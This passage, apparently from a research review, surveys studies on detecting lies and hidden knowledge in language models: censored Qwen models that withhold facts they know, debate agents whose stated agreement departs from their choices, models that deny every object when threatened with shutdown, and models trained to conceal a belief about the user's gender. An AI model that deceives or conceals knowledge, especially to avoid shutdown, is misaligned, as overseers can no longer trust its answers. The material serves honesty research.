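Researchers still use the same comparison. One test in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts an answer as a lie if it differs from the model's answer under neutral conditions.

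### When the neutral answer is already false

This comparison fails if a model also gives false answers to neutral questions. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Chinese models trained to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Two Qwen3 models often gave false answers to plain questions but sometimes gave truthful ones, which suggests they had the information. If such a model gave the same false answer to three neutral questions, the MASK procedure would record that answer as the model's belief and count repeating it under pressure as honest.

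Casademunt and colleagues drew ten answers to each of 90 questions and counted a fact as recovered if more answers stated it than contradicted it. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, produced 26% of the facts before training on general examples of honesty and 73% after it. Those examples were unrelated to the censored subjects, so the extra facts must already have been stored in the model. Before the training, ten answers per question had therefore missed nearly two thirds of the facts that the model produced afterwards.

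The counting rule works like a vote, so it can hide the most informative answer. If one answer in ten states a fact and two contradict it, the rule selects the false claim, even though the one true answer suggests that the model has learned the fact. But many of the missing facts may simply have been left out. The researchers also chose questions that had produced many false answers in an earlier test, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary subjects.

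### Reported agreement and the option an agent holds

Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, tested whether agents' statements of agreement during a debate match changes in their positions. Groups of two or three models debated 50 opinion questions from international surveys. In each turn, an agent replied to another agent's message, reported how much it agreed with it, and restated its choice among the survey's options.

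Some turns included a friendly instruction to seek common ground, and others a hostile one to test the other position and avoid easy agreement. The table shows how often agents reported strong agreement.

| Group | Friendly | No tone instruction | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, same model | 92.3% | 87.3% | 16.7% |
| Two agents, same model family | 81.0% | 69.7% | 19.3% |
| Two agents, different families | 70.7% | 66.7% | 9.7% |
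| Three agents, same model | 96.3% | 92.4% | 14.0% |
| Three agents, same model family | 83.6% | 76.3% | 15.2% |
| Three agents, different families | 70.7% | 64.7% | 9.5% |

The agents' choices hardly changed. In the same six setups, an agent's last choice matched its first in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons.

A model's reported agreement can differ from its choice on the survey question because the report is about another agent's message. In one debate, GPT-5.6 Terra and a model called Inkling both completely disagreed that university matters more for boys than for girls. Under a hostile instruction, Terra criticised two of Inkling's reasons but still reported strong agreement with its message. Inkling accepted the criticisms and kept its choice.

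Qian also secretly instructed some agents to oppose the message they were answering. Agents replying to them reported mild disagreement in 76.0% of replies, up from 25.7%. But the agents that faced this opposition changed their choice only 7.7% of the time, compared with 6.4% in ordinary debates.

These steady choices aren't good evidence of firm beliefs. Before Qwen3.8-27B stated an answer, it gave an average probability of 45.9% to the option it later chose. Once its answer was part of the conversation, the probability was 93.0%. Qian attributes the increase to the model having stated an answer, which fits the anchoring that Kumaran and colleagues found. Some of the increase may also come from the reasoning behind that answer, because Qian measured both probabilities with reasoning switched off. Qian does not claim that reported agreement, the text of a reply or a change of choice can establish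 a belief on its own.

### One model as writer and judge

A model with a settled understanding of a concept should apply it the same way when it writes something and when it checks the result. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested this with ten models and 491 concepts. In one test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, then answered its own question. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the six-yard line on a football pitch as an example of something with certain properties, then denied that it had all of them.

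They corrected the agreement between writing and judging for chance:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The score for self-agreement is 0 at chance and 1 when a model always agrees with itself, so a model that agrees with itself 80% of the time on a yes-or-no test scores (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.6. Averaged over the models, the score was 0.89 when they gave a valid example of a concept and then judged it, and 0.60 when they listed several examples. It was −0.08, about chance, when they deliberately wrote an incomplete explanation for a right answer and then assessed it. Mancoridis and Hitzig ran 200 of the trials five times each, and on average 92.3% of runs gave the most common result, so most of the disagreements were not random.

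More consistent models repeated more of the medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed, even after accounting for scores on a medical exam. In the study's statistical model, going from chance to perfect consistency roughly tripled the odds of a mistake.

This result compares only ten models and doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept. The relationship also became much weaker without the test of incomplete explanations. Some of the apparent consistency may come from models tending to approve whatever they are asked to judge. The result is a reason not to choose a model for its consistency alone, but it doesn't mean that a consistent answer is more likely to be wrong.

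### Using more questions to catch a lie

Answers that can't all be true reveal a falsehood even without an answer key. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) had models secretly choose an object from a short list, as in the game Twenty Questions. After a few questions, the researchers copied the conversation and asked about a different object in each copy. A model that answered "no" in every copy had contradicted itself.

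When the instructions threatened to shut the model down if it lost, Gemini 2.5 Flash denied every object in 26.72% of games and Qwen3-235B in 42.00%, while GPT-4o never did. None of the three did so without such a threat, so random variation is an unlikely explanation. But a model can also end up denying every object because it switched objects in one copy of the conversation. That breaks the rules, but it differs from denying its current choice. The test also misses a model that consistently claims the wrong object. The results therefore show how often models contradicted themselves, but not what share of lies the test catches.

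Another approach is to ask the model about its earlier answer. Casademunt and colleagues found that the censored models could classify their own answers as true or false almost as well as an uncensored model when the prompt presented the answers as another model's work. Asking a model directly whether it had said anything inaccurate was less reliable. The smaller model reported inaccuracies more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

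Cooney and colleagues tested such methods on models told to lie and on models trained to lie. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers identified as honest. Random guessing scores 0.5 on this measure.

| What the detector uses | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
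| Internal activity when the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Internal activity during the original answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |

Follow-up questions worked well on the prompted lies but poorly on the trained ones. Badly chosen thresholds may explain part of the drop, because the AUROCs on trained lies were 0.62 for the unrelated questions and 0.75 for the direct one. The first method also failed on some prompted versions of the trained lies, so the type of lie mattered as well as the training. All the trained models came from two closely related Qwen models, so it is hard to know how far these results apply to other models.

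To test a lie detector, researchers need to know which statements are lies. Cooney and colleagues trained some models to believe that the user was a woman but to deny knowing the user's gender. When translating into French, these models used feminine endings and mentioned the user's gender in their written reasoning. On new tasks of this kind, the models showed the belief 60% to 78% of the time.

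Another language model that read this reasoning detected the trained lies with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It had an advantage because the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning clearly showed the belief. They acknowledge that this is circular, because proving that a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection. If a model maintained a falsehood in its answers, its reasoning and every related task, such a test would never include that falsehood as a known lie.
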